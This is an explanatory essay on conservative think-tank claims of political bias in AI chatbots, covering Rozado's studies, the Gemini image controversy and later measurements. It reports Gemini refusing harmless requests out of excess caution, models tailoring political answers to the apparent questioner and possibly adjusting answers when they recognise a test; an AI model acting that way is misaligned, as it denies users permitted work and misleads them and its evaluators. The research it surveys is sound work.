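# The Manhattan Institute and City Journal on political bias in AI, from ChatGPT and Google Gemini to the "Preventing Woke AI" order

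## The first tests of ChatGPT, 2023

The Manhattan Institute is a conservative, free-market think tank in New York, and City Journal is its magazine. Since early 2023, writers for both have argued that the leading AI chatbots lean to the political left. The argument began with a batch of online quizzes, and by July 2025 it had reached the White House, which issued an executive order against "woke AI". Critics use this label for systems they think favour progressive positions on race, sex and identity. The more neutral term is "political bias", which means a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one side of politics, whether or not anyone intended it.

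Antony Fisher and William J. Casey founded the Manhattan Institute in 1977, according to the institute's *Our Story*. It took its present name in 1981 and started City Journal in 1990 in response to the decline of New York. Its two main figures on AI bias are David Rozado and Christopher Rufo. Rozado, who ran the 2023 tests, wrote from outside the institute as an associate professor at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology. His earlier research dealt with word use in large collections of news text. Rufo, whose part came later with the executive order, is a writer and film-maker best known for his campaign against critical race theory. He joined City Journal as a contributing editor in 2019 and the institute as a senior fellow in 2021, and City Journal's page *Christopher F. Rufo* now also lists him as director of its Logos Initiative.

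### How a chatbot acquires a political lean

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, runs on a large language model. Developers build these models in stages, and any stage can introduce a political lean.

Chatbots like ChatGPT begin with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, gives the mix for GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, as 60% material crawled from the internet, 22% curated web content, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia. If the people who write most of that text lean one way, the most likely continuation of a political sentence will tend to lean that way too. This was Rozado's early guess about ChatGPT. In December 2022, the British online magazine UnHerd quoted his view that the training text probably over-represented establishment sources,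 and he later pointed to surveys showing that most journalists and academics are on the left.

The developer then makes the base model conversational by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected examples of how to answer. Human raters also judge the model's replies, and training adjusts the model towards the replies they prefer. Raters have political views, and their instructions may reflect political views as well. Brookings suggested that this feedback might be a much larger source of bias than the training text, and cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the raters' bias made him most nervous. Finally, the company can add filters, which are separate rules or programs that block or flag certain content. UnHerd attributed much of the bias to this last step, specifically to explicit OpenAI policies.

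Rozado listed all these possibilities but did not try to estimate how much each contributed to the lean. He could hardly have done so, since he saw only the finished product.

### Fifteen questionnaires

*Danger in the Machine* (Rozado, 2023), a brief that the Manhattan Institute published on 14 March 2023, reports ChatGPT's results on 15 political-orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place respondents on a political scale. The Political Compass Test, which researchers have used most on chatbots, has 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each statement, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, left to right in economics and libertarian to authoritarian in social matters.

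Rozado typed every test question into ChatGPT, copied the replies into the online version of the test, and recorded the result. The answers were rated left of centre on 14 of the 15 tests and moderate on the other, the Nolan Test. Repeat runs gave similar results. Among other positions, the replies opposed the death penalty and favoured abortion rights, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it mostly answered that it had none, and he particularly objected to the mismatch between those answers and the test results. He published the same results for academic readers in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023).

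The tally of 14 out of 15 is good evidence of a consistent direction, but weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be. Three of the tests come from a single quiz website, IDRlabs, and two of those appear to be the same test in English and Spanish. The tests also did not all use the same version of ChatGPT. According to an endnote, 14 of them used the version of 9 January 2023. That version declined some questions in the Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz, so for that test Rozado used answers from the version of 15 December 2022, which had answered every question.

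Other researchers found a similar left-leaning bias at about the same time. A German team gave ChatGPT 630 political statements and called its outlook "pro-environmental, left-libertarian", The Decoder reported. In April 2023 Brookings gave ChatGPT pairs of opposite assertions and allowed it to reply only "Support" or "Not support". ChatGPT supported the claim that undocumented immigrants benefit American society and rejected the opposite claim. Its answers on abortion, single-payer health care and taxes on high incomes were also consistently left-leaning. But it rejected both the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and the claim that it would be bad policy, so testing only one of those claims would have suggested an opinion that its other answer contradicted.

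### The moderation filter

The brief's other large experiment tested OpenAI's moderation system, a separate language model that scored text for hatefulness so that an application could block the text or warn the user. Rozado wanted to know whether the score depended on whom the text insulted.

He combined each of 356 adjectives for bad traits and behaviour with each of 19 sentence templates, which made 6,764 sentences for every group he tested. In a made-up example, the template "All [group] are [adjective]" and the adjective "dishonest" produce "All women are dishonest" and "All men are dishonest". The two sentences differ only in the group, so any gap between their scores comes from how the filter treats that word.

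The filter was much more likely to flag an insult to women than the same insult to men, and more likely to flag insults to liberals and Democrats than to conservatives and Republicans. In the chart of all the groups, disabled people, Black people and gay people are at the top, and Republicans and wealthy people are at the bottom. Rozado thought the filter mostly protected the groups that the left regards as disadvantaged. He also reported that old people, poor people and people with little education got no special protection, which did not fit that interpretation.

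Rozado measured the size of these gaps with eta-squared, which is the variation between the group averages divided by all the variation in the scores. For women and men it was 0.078, so the group named in the sentence accounted for 7.8% of the variation. The other 92% came from everything else, chiefly how nasty the adjective was and how the template used it. Eta-squared was 0.066 for ideological labels and 0.024 for party. The party figure slightly overstates the partisan gap, because the comparison had four labels ("Democrats", "Democrat voters", "Republicans" and "Republican voters") and so includes differences between a party's two names. The brief also reports p-values with hundreds of zeros after the decimal point, but with thousands of sentences per group, even a modest gap will produce p-values that small.

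The gender result still matters. For two groups of equal size, a 0.078 share of the variation means that the averages lie nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation apart, which most social scientists would call a medium effect. The share also depends on the word list. Adjectives that differ widely in severity add to the total variation, so the group accounts for less of it. A list of equally harsh words with the same gap between women and men would give a higher figure. And if a firm blocks everything that scores above a cut-off, a moderate difference in score can mean that a sentence near the cut-off is blocked when it is about one group and allowed when it is about the other.

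One can defend extra protection for people who suffer more abuse. As Rozado himself noted, that argument does not justify the party result, which was small, because hardly anyone thinks of Democrats as a vulnerable group. The experiment is evidence about a filter in January 2023, not about what ChatGPT wrote when someone asked it about tax.

### RightWingGPT and the case for neutrality

Rozado built a chatbot with the opposite lean to show how easily a model's politics can be changed. He started from a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, closely related to ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it on 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers to political questions. He picked these by hand, drawing in part on conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell and Milton Friedman, and enlarged the set by using another OpenAI model to rephrase the questions. He wanted the chatbot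 to be traditional on family and religion, in favour of low taxes and free markets, hawkish abroad, and willing to trade some civil liberties for security. The computing cost less than $300. The chatbot, which he called RightWingGPT, scored consistently right of centre on political-orientation tests that he had kept out of the training, and the people he invited to a private demonstration also judged it right of centre.

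A few hundred examples were enough to move a model across the political spectrum, which counts against the idea that the training text fixes a chatbot's politics for good. This does not show that OpenAI had pushed ChatGPT leftwards through fine-tuning, or on purpose. The test scores are also a little weaker as evidence than they look, because much of the training consisted of answering questions of the same type. The brief includes no measurement of whether the model got worse at anything else.

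Rozado recommended neutrality, not RightWingGPT, as the remedy, because he feared that people would choose chatbots that shared their politics and drift further apart. He distinguished questions of fact from questions of value. He thought a chatbot could state flatly that vaccines do not cause autism, because the evidence settles the question. It should not take a stance on abortion, immigration quotas, gender roles or the death penalty, which evidence alone cannot settle, but should give the user reliable sources from several sides. He also wanted developers to be open about how their systems work, and suggested that outside bodies publish report cards on bias.

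Some replies are harder than others to classify as fact or judgement. For example, he counted as left-leaning the replies that corporations exploit developing countries and that white people benefit from privilege. Claims like these mix fact with judgement, and people disagree about how much of each they contain.

He does not recommend any legislation. The Manhattan Institute's press release, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), was more political. It warned that the Biden administration's equity policies could embed bias in federal agencies' AI systems, a concern that does not appear in the brief. Brookings agreed that ChatGPT leaned left. It held that the government should not regulate the political bias of language models and that the First Amendment forbids it from doing so.

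### What a forced choice measures

The most serious objection to these tests came later in 2023 from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*. They were responding to a different paper, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues's *More human than human* (2023), but much of what they wrote applies to Rozado too. They asked ChatGPT for its opinion on the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. With GPT-4, it declined to give one on 52 of them (84%) and answered directly on 5. With the older GPT-3.5, which most people then used, it declined on 33 and answered directly on 24. When they made it pick a multiple-choice option, both versions answered directly about 80% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that real users do not talk to chatbots in multiple choice, and that what matters is whether a chatbot nudges people in ordinary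 conversation.

(Their complaint that Motoki and colleagues had tested an older model instead of ChatGPT does not touch Rozado, who worked by hand in ChatGPT itself.)

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested the objection in a series of experiments. They first reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test and found that 10 had forced the models to choose an answer. Rozado, for example, had added "please choose one of the following" to his prompts. When the researchers stopped forcing a choice, three of the four GPT models they tested never picked an option and the fourth did so once. They reasoned that one cannot infer much from a model's answer if it gives one only under pressure.

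They also found that small changes in wording greatly changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when they asked how it "perceived" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when they told it to "state" its opinion. Those two results are farther apart than Joe Biden and Donald Trump are on the test's own website. When they asked for a blog post or a speech instead of a multiple-choice answer, GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 statements, mostly from agreeing to disagreeing. About two thirds of the switches on economic questions were to the right, so the multiple-choice format had exaggerated this model's leftward economic lean.

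Under all ten wordings that Röttger and colleagues tried, both of the models they followed closely stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, though their distance from the centre varied. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the fixed format as the only practical way to compare millions of responses, and cites Rozado's 2024 follow-up covering 24 models, which found that different tests pointed the same way. A model that declines to choose may still be one-sided. When Röttger and colleagues read a sample of 100 non-answers, 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for only one.

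The Political Compass Test is a poor instrument. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) notes that nobody has validated it scientifically and that its scoring rules are not public. But its flaws do not obviously favour Rozado's conclusion. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, counted 36 right-leaning statements in the test and 20 left-leaning ones, so a model that tends to agree with statements would score further to the right.

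In the same paper, Törnberg and Schimmel gave three questionnaires to six models, all newer than the ones Rozado tested in 2023, and all six leaned left. They then added one sentence in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, this cut the share of answers closer to Democratic than to Republican opinion from 70–77%, depending on the model, to 14–43%. Claiming to be a progressive Democrat changed the answers much less. With no introduction, the models mostly identified the questioner as a researcher or pollster, and when asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Questionnaire results therefore seem to partly reflect a model's tendency to fit its answers to the person it is apparently talking to, which makes it hard to sum up the model's bias in a single number.

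I think Rozado's questionnaires show only that ChatGPT in early 2023 usually chose the left-leaning option when pressed to choose. They could not establish how far left it was or what an ordinary user would have noticed.

Researchers have since moved towards tests that look more like normal use. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) pairs agree-or-disagree questions with free text. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) models its prompts on requests from real chat logs, partly out of concern that a model may recognise a quiz question as a test and adjust its answer. Rozado had also widened his methods by his next report for the institute, in January 2025.

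## The Google Gemini image controversy, February 2024

Rozado found ChatGPT's political lean by asking it questions that few users would ask. A year later, in February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images that were plainly wrong, and the argument about political bias in AI became front-page news.

### From launch to apology

In early February 2024, Google added image generation, including images of people, to its chatbot, which it was renaming from Bard to Gemini. On 21 February an X account called End Wokeness posted Gemini's images of America's Founding Fathers, Vikings and the Pope. Wolfe (2024) reproduced the post the next morning in the libertarian magazine Reason, and wrote that Gemini could not depict history without forcing the people in it to be nonwhite. Other users asked for German soldiers of 1943, intending to get Nazis. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities'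 *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, the people in all these images were almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations or otherwise non-white.

Google had paused the feature by midday on 22 February, Morris (2024) reported for Fortune in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. The pause applied only to pictures of people. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, apologised in a post called *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* and named two faults.

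One problem was that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without making an exception for requests that should not produce a range. Google wanted variety because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want a single ethnicity every time. Variety is also fine in a picture of someone walking a dog, who could be of any ethnicity, but it makes a picture of the Founding Fathers historically false.

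The other fault, Raghavan wrote, was that the model became far more cautious over time than Google had intended and refused harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive. This would explain the complaint that Gemini refused to draw white people even when a user asked for them. Raghavan said that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group, and that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that.

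He did not explain how the tuning worked. A developer can train the image model to produce more variety, or have the chatbot add words to the user's request before passing it on, and the two methods would need different repairs. He also did not explain why the caution had grown or how the feature had got past Google's own testers. He did say that the feature ran on Imagen 2, a separate image model.

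### A faulty tool or a grievance

Raghavan described the episode as a product failure, and GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race* explained it in much the same way. An image tool usually offers several varied pictures for each request, so a request for a skyscraper produces different architectural styles. A tool that doesn't understand history will also vary details that should stay fixed. The images of German soldiers are good evidence for this explanation, since it is hard to think of a progressive agenda served by putting Black and Asian people in Nazi uniform.

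Still, somebody at Google chose variety as the default, and nobody made sure factual accuracy took priority over it. Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, thought the panic was really about the people who build AI, not AI itself.

The Australian Academy of the Humanities saw the controversy mainly as a culture war. It placed the accusations in a longer campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), meaning policies to improve the representation and treatment of disadvantaged groups. Its examples were James Damore, who wrote a memo at Google arguing that biology explained the shortage of women in technology, and Elon Musk, who had said that "DEI must die". It argued that conservatives had seized on some technical inaccuracies and presented them as proof of a woke plot. That may well explain why people were so angry and so quick to assume the errors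 were intentional. It doesn't refute the complaint, because Google agreed that the pictures were wrong and that its own tuning for variety had helped to produce them.

### What Google's tests measured

City Journal's response, *Leaving Gemini in the Dust*, had been published by 20 March 2024, when RealClearBooks linked to it. City Journal argued that the problem went beyond tuning, because Google had measured bias by how far a system avoided stereotypical pictures of white people and men, regardless of historical accuracy. Software built to satisfy that measure would treat an all-white group of Founding Fathers as a stereotype and "update" it.

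The evidence for this was a section on "representational harms" in Google's technical paper on its language models, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023). But that section describes how Google's researchers tested written answers with standard sets of questions about stereotypes. In some of these, the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In a made-up example, "he" must refer to either a nurse or a patient, and the model's answer is right or wrong. Another set, BBQ, is scored from −1 for answers that counter stereotypes to 1 for answers that reinforce them. The Gemini models averaged close to zero, whereas Google would have been aiming for −1 if it had wanted diversity above all else.

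The image tests had the model describe pictures, whereas the feature that caused the scandal generated them. The researchers compared the quality of the model's captions for people of different skin tones and apparent genders, and checked whether it made unfounded guesses about them, such as their level of education. They ran similar tests on video, but none of the bias tests in the section had the model draw a person.

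City Journal also quoted a line about finding "new ways to measure bias and stereotyping, going beyond binary gender and common stereotypes". The line describes a plan for future work in the *Gemini* paper. The researchers wanted new tests because their models already scored close to 99% on most of the old ones.

A short passage elsewhere in the paper covers image generation, but it describes Gemini models producing pictures directly, without Imagen 2. In its example, which is about knitting ideas, the model is shown a cat and a dog made of blue and yellow yarn, receives two new colours, and comes up with a green avocado with a pink seed. Google's summary of its risk assessments for the developer versions of the models lists text, image and video as inputs but only text as an output.

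City Journal identified the broad cause correctly but used the wrong evidence. Raghavan's post would have been much better evidence, since he admitted that Google had tuned the feature for variety. The closest passage in the paper is a line about reducing bias through guidelines on content that "reflects our global user base". City Journal left out that the same paragraph gives priority to neutral answers based on consensus facts, and to several perspectives where no consensus exists. The specific claim that a bias metric penalized accuracy and thereby produced the pictures remains unsupported.

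*Google Gemini's Woke Catechism*, a blog post from From the New World, used the same passages. It called the section on representational harms a "smoking gun" and the likely direct cause of Gemini's refusals. The same objection applies more strongly to this post because it also claimed that Google had intentionally made an "anti-white" AI.

### Rozado's study of 24 models

City Journal next argued that the market would solve the problem. It cited a report by Rozado for the claim that Anthropic's Claude, X's Grok and a small open model called Zephyr 7B Beta were "almost politically neutral". It reasoned that companies had good reason to build such models because a centrist chatbot matches the beliefs of more users.

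The report appears to be *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, a study that Rozado (2024) circulated that February. The journal PLOS ONE published it on 31 July, according to Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?*. Between December 2023 and January 2024, Rozado gave 11 political-orientation tests to 24 conversational models, including Gemini, Claude and Grok. Each model took each test ten times, for a total of 2,640 completed tests. A script put each question in a new chat, surrounded by randomly chosen wording that pressed the model to pick an answer. GPT-3.5 then matched each reply to one of the permitted options. Rozado checked 119 of these matches himself and agreed with 93%.

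Most of the tests put most of the models left of centre. On the Political Compass Test, where each axis runs from −10 to 10, the models averaged −3.69 on economic questions and −4.19 on social ones. On a quiz that compares answers with party platforms, their answers matched the Democrats and Greens more closely than the Republicans and Libertarians. The Nolan Test was again the exception. It rated most of the models as moderate, which Rozado took as a reason to examine the validity of such tests more closely.

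Rozado did not single out Claude, Grok and Zephyr as neutral, either in the study or in his own plain-language summary of it. He was struck by how similar the models were, even though so many different organisations had built them. The scores for individual models appear only in charts, so City Journal may have judged by eye from one of those. But three neutral models are hard to reconcile with the published averages, at least on the social axis of the Political Compass Test, where the standard deviation was 1.63. If three models had scored zero, they would account for almost all of that spread, and the other 21 would need practically identical scores. The Nolan Test doesn't support the claim either, since it rated most of the models as centrist and so gives no reason to single out these three. The Australian Academy of the Humanities remarked that Grok, Musk's "anti-woke" chatbot, had disappointed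 him by being no less woke than its competitors.

One might defend City Journal on Claude by pointing to refusals. An older, lighter version, Claude Instant, gave no usable answer 31% of the time, mostly because it said it had no political preferences, and GPT-4 did the same 33% of the time. For an ordinary user that is a kind of neutrality. Rozado's script repeated the question up to ten times until it got an answer, so the scores mostly leave it out. (He accepted that forcing a choice was a fair objection to his method. He rejected the suggestion that the results were arbitrary, because changes of wording and repeat runs typically moved a model's score by only about 8%.)

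The study supports City Journal on one point, that a centrist model is easy to make. Rozado fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5, one to lean left, one to lean right and one to reconcile the two sides. He trained the third, DepolarizingGPT, on about 14,000 pieces of text, many written by another model, and it scored closer to the centre than the other two.

It is less clear whether companies would want to make one. After a year of fierce competition, almost all the models in Rozado's sample still leaned left. One explanation he considered was that the models had picked up ChatGPT's politics because developers trained them partly on its output, though he doubted that this could account for every model. To the extent that it's true, more competitors would mean more models with the same lean. People may also choose a chatbot because it is good at writing code, even if they dislike its views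 on tax. Competition might instead produce the partisan chatbots that Rozado had feared in 2023.

City Journal quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who wanted AI systems to be diverse for the same reason that the press has to be. But a diverse press includes left-wing and right-wing papers, which is closer to what Rozado feared than to the centrist models that City Journal expected. Google's decision to pause the feature within about a day of the End Wokeness post is better evidence that market pressure works, because bad publicity seems to have been enough to prompt it.

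Rozado's tests measure the political opinions a model expresses in text, whereas the Gemini images showed historical errors. A model's politics and its historical accuracy can vary independently. It could score in the middle of the Political Compass and still draw a Black George Washington. City Journal conflated the two when it wrote that a centrist model would also be closer to "objective reality".

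Rozado was also more careful about motive than City Journal, which wrote of Google's "decision to conform Gemini to a far-left viewpoint". He warned that his results were not evidence that companies had deliberately put political preferences into their models, and suggested that the lean might have arisen accidentally from the instructions given to human raters or from prevailing cultural norms. He could not determine which stage of training was responsible. Five base models scored near the centre, but 42% of their replies were unusable and their scores were similar to those of random answers.

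### The alleged government influence

City Journal thought that the market would work only if government stayed out of the way, and that government had already interfered. Google had worked with outside groups that had expertise in areas named in the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit that November. City Journal concluded that Gemini's politics were "partially tied" to American and British policy.

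The passage in the *Gemini* paper is about safety testing. Google chose the groups for their expertise in subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, cyber-security, and whether a model could copy itself without human help. The list also includes "neutrality and factuality" and "representational and distributional harms", the item on which City Journal's argument depends. Google gave the groups guidance on the scope of the work, but each designed its own tests and wrote its own report. They tested a fine-tuned December 2023 version of the Gemini Ultra language model and could not inspect its internal workings. The paper does not describe them testing the image feature.

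This shows that government documents helped determine which subjects Google had outsiders test. It doesn't show that any official or outside group asked for more diverse pictures, and City Journal offered no other evidence. It is plausible, though, that when the White House names bias as a risk, a company has another reason to be seen working on it, and staff who already favour tuning for variety have a stronger argument to make to their managers. Establishing even this weaker claim would require internal messages or the groups' reports. From the New World called the affair the first documented case of a government changing a model's political views and suggested it might breach the Fourteenth Amendment, but conceded that it might take legal or congressional action to find out how far the Biden administration had been involved.

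City Journal proposed that the House of Representatives use its oversight powers to expose coordination between government and AI companies, and expected the resulting lawsuits and public anger to discourage more of it. This fits its general position, because the target is pressure from officials and not the opinions of a chatbot. But a committee would find it hard to stay within that limit. A company summoned to explain its bias tests to hostile congressmen may well change its product to please them, which is also government influence. City Journal did not ask for a federal standard of neutrality, but the executive order of July 2025, which used the Gemini pictures as an example, set one for the models that federal agencies buy.

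## The January 2025 report and later measurements

In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado accepted the main objection to his earlier work, that questionnaires are a poor guide to how AI systems behave in ordinary use. He kept the questionnaires but added three methods that examine longer pieces of writing. The Manhattan Institute published the report on 23 January 2025. In its press release, *New Report Highlights Political Bias in AI Amid Historic Trump Administration Investment*, the institute linked the report to the $500 billion of AI infrastructure that the new administration had just announced.

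Rozado tested 20 conversational models, 6 base models and 2 models that he had slanted on purpose, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT. The last two served as a check on the method, which should place them on opposite sides of the political spectrum if it is sound.

Each model wrote 810 pieces of policy advice for the United States, from 30 prompts on each of 27 topics. It also wrote 4,350 pieces of commentary on public figures, from 15 prompts on each of 290 politicians, Supreme Court justices and journalists.

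### Phrases from Congress

Rozado's first method, which was new to research on AI, was to compare chatbots' wording with that of members of Congress. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro had measured the slant of newspapers the same way in 2010, treating "death tax" as Republican wording and "estate tax" as Democratic.

He took the remarks in the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022 and scored every two-word phrase by how unevenly the parties used it:

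χ² = (R·d − D·r)² / [(R + D)(R + r)(D + d)(r + d)]

Here R and D are the number of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and r and d are the number of times they used all other phrases. The score is zero if the phrase makes up the same share of both parties' speech. Rozado kept the 1,000 highest-scoring phrases for each party. The Democratic list includes "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican list includes "illegal immigrants", "religious freedom" and "government spending".

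He then compared how often a model used these 2,000 phrases with how often each party did. The measure is a difference between two distances:

slant = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

JSD stands for Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. To calculate it, one averages the two sets, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with nothing in common. A negative slant means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'.

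In an example with invented numbers, there are only two phrases, "minimum wage" and "tax increases". Democrats use them in the ratio 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and the model 60 to 40. The model's divergence is 0.035 from the Democrats and 0.125 from the Republicans. Its slant is 0.035 − 0.125 = −0.09, so the model sounds somewhat more like a Democrat.

All 20 conversational models scored on the Democratic side. The base models did too, but by much less. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets and compared the results with ratings from AllSides, a company that classifies outlets from left to right. The two correlated strongly, at 0.80.

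That correlation shows that the method puts outlets in roughly the right order. It is weaker evidence about where the neutral point is, because adding the same amount to every outlet's score would leave the correlation at 0.80. This matters because, as Rozado acknowledged, Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. In the invented example, if ordinary people also used the two phrases in the ratio 60 to 40, a model with no politics would score −0.09. Rozado had dropped phrases that were rare in The New York Times, but that doesn't make the two remaining lists equally common. Consistent with this concern, RightwingGPT landed only slightly on the Republican side, while LeftwingGPT landed far to the Democratic side.

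The prompts may have added to the problem. One policy topic was "voting rights", a phrase on the Democratic list, so a model that repeated the topic's name would be using a Democratic phrase. Other topics, such as states' rights and the Second Amendment, may have had the opposite effect.

### Advice, sentiment and quizzes

For the second method, Rozado had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. He scored these labels as −1, 0 and 1 and averaged the scores. Every conversational model gave mostly left-leaning recommendations, and the base models again leaned left, but less strongly.

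The third method used the same grader to label the tone of the commentary about public figures as negative, neutral or positive. The prompts were bland, such as a request for the most important facts about someone. Conversational models wrote more positively about people on the left than about people on the right. A user might notice tone more readily than the frequency of particular phrases, but differences in tone are harder to interpret. An accurate summary of a politician's career can be unflattering, and equally prominent Republicans and Democrats may not have had equally successful careers.

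Both methods depend on the grader, and Rozado reported no comparison of its labels with human judgements. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models it tested often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised far-left articles 19.2% of the time and far-right ones only 2.0% of the time. If GPT-4o mini has the same tendency, some of the advice it labelled left-leaning was centrist. That could hardly explain the whole result, though, since the grader placed RightwingGPT's advice mostly on the right.

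Finally, each model took three political-orientation tests ten times, including the Political Compass Test. The conversational models scored left of centre on both economic and social questions. The base models scored near the centre, which they had not done under the other three methods. This may be because their answers were often incoherent.

### The ranking

To combine the four methods, Rozado converted each result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations between a model and the average of the sample. He then averaged each model's four z-scores and ranked the conversational models from least to most biased. Google's small open model Gemma 1.1 2b came first and xAI's Grok second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was sixth, GPT-4o seventeenth, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash nineteenth and twentieth.

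City Journal wrote in 2024 that Claude, Grok and Zephyr 7B Beta were almost neutral. All three were in the top six of the new ranking, with Zephyr fifth, but Rozado wrote that even the top six had a moderate leftward tilt. City Journal seems to have picked out three of the less slanted models but overstated how neutral they were.

The ranking doesn't measure how slanted any model is, because a z-score of zero means average for the sample, not neutral. If all the models had moved the same distance to the left, the order would have stayed the same. Giving the four methods equal weight was also a choice, and Rozado warned that a different mix might change the order.

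Wherever Rozado's ranking includes several sizes of an open model, the smaller ones rank as less biased, a pattern he didn't discuss. Llama 2's 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, for example, rank fourth, ninth and eleventh, and Gemma's 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions rank first and sixteenth. *Large Means Left* (2025) reports the same tendency on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties. Larger models might absorb more of the politics in their training. Or small models might write vaguer text, as Rozado suspected of base models, which would give any test less to detect. In that case, the smaller Gemma ranks first partly because it is a weak model.

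### Causes and remedies

Rozado thought the slight lean of the base models probably came from their training text. He had earlier blamed journalists, academics and Wikipedia, but now noted that their work probably makes up only a small part of that text, and he called the source of the lean an open question. Conversational models leaned more strongly, which suggested to him that fine-tuning and human feedback amplify the lean. He acknowledged that this difference might not be real, since incoherent base models are hard to measure.

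He repeated his 2024 warning that the lean was not necessarily deliberate. For example, raters might choose the answers they believed their employer wanted.

Later that month, Rozado advised the new administration in City Journal. He wrote that trying to mandate neutrality was "inherently fraught" because people who disagree about values will also disagree about what is neutral. He argued that strict federal oversight would break with the Republican tradition of opposing overregulation, and that at least half the country would distrust it. He also saw a conflict of interest, because Elon Musk was close to the administration and owned a rival chatbot. Rozado preferred better vetting of training data, research into how models reach their answers, and routine testing by independent bodies. He had recommended no legislation in 2023, but he now thought that a law requiring companies to disclose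 their training methods and known biases could win support from both parties.

The report went further, suggesting that governments require the AI systems they buy to meet criteria for transparency, interpretability and "bias mitigation". This is partly compatible with the article, because a purchasing rule binds only companies that want to sell to the government, and a buyer can demand disclosure without defining neutrality. But officials need a definition of bias to judge whether a company has reduced it enough, and Rozado had just explained why people don't agree on one.

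He also wrote in City Journal that companies might correct themselves to please the administration, perhaps only cosmetically. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, written after early October 2025, tested a similar claim by giving two political quizzes to seven chatbots, using the wording of Rozado's 2024 prompts. It found no meaningful move to the right among the mainstream chatbots except Grok.

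Grok's move to the right was at least partly deliberate. In July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. Although Grok had moved right on the Political Compass Test, it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the Pew Research Center's quiz. It is evidently much easier to change a chatbot's answer to one question than to change its politics as a whole.

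### What users see

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model had written each one, and they made 180,126 evaluations, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

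On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' responses are stronger evidence, because partisans have no obvious motive to find bias in favour of their own side.

OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, which on average were indistinguishable from neutral. xAI's models seemed the second most slanted. Rozado, by contrast, had ranked xAI's Grok among the least biased models and Google's Gemini as the most biased.

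Hall accepted that perceptions are an imperfect measure, since an answer can be accurate and still seem slanted. But most of the questions were about values. One model wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness" and left out victims' families and deterrence. Raters could see that as one-sided without knowing any disputed facts. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and said they would be more likely to use the model. That gives some support to City Journal's 2024 argument that neutrality would be good for business.

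### Tests by the developers

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of their own in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another OpenAI model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating political opinions as the tested model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, the worst of which had scored 0.138. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more biased replies than strongly worded conservative ones.

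OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. The estimate includes replies that have nothing to do with politics, such as recipes and code, so the share of political replies that are biased would be far more useful.

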